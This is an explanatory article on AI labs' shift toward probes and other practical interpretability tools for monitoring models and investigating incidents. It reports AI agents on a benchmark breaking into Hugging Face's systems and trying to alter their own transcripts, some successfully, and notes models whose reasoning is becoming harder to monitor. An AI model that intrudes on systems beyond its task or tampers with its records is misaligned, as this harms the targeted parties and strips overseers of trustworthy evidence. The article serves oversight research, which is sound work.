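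Monitors that read text are still useful. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. A probe would not have depended on those transcripts, but nobody read the model's activations during the incident, so we don't know what one would have found.

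### Why the laboratories turned to these tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this goal still seems far out of reach, while partial understanding has already proved useful. Their main example is Anthropic's use of a steering vector to reduce a model's evaluation awareness before its release. They add that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve agents, complex environments and long written reasoning.

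The team also concluded that it had measured progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. It had also predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of input, but this was largely false. The team now tests its work on concrete tasks and tries simple methods first, including prompting, steering and probing. Testing on concrete tasks favours probes, because a developer can measure how many attacks a probe catches without first explaining the whole network.

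One reader objected that choosing projects by expected usefulness steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity that often leads to important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team does not rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with more time.

A year later, Anthropic gave different reasons for a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company increasingly needs to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training and use, and it worries that written reasoning will reveal less of what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

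Lindsey's other reason is the need to investigate incidents, which often requires finding out why a model acted as it did. After the Hugging Face breach, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Investigators can usually recompute the activations if the weights and the text survive, but not if an agent has altered the text. In the earlier example, saving every activation would take about 16 gigabytes per layer for every million tokens. Saving one probe score per token would take about 2 megabytes per million tokens, so a developer can keep the scores from every run.
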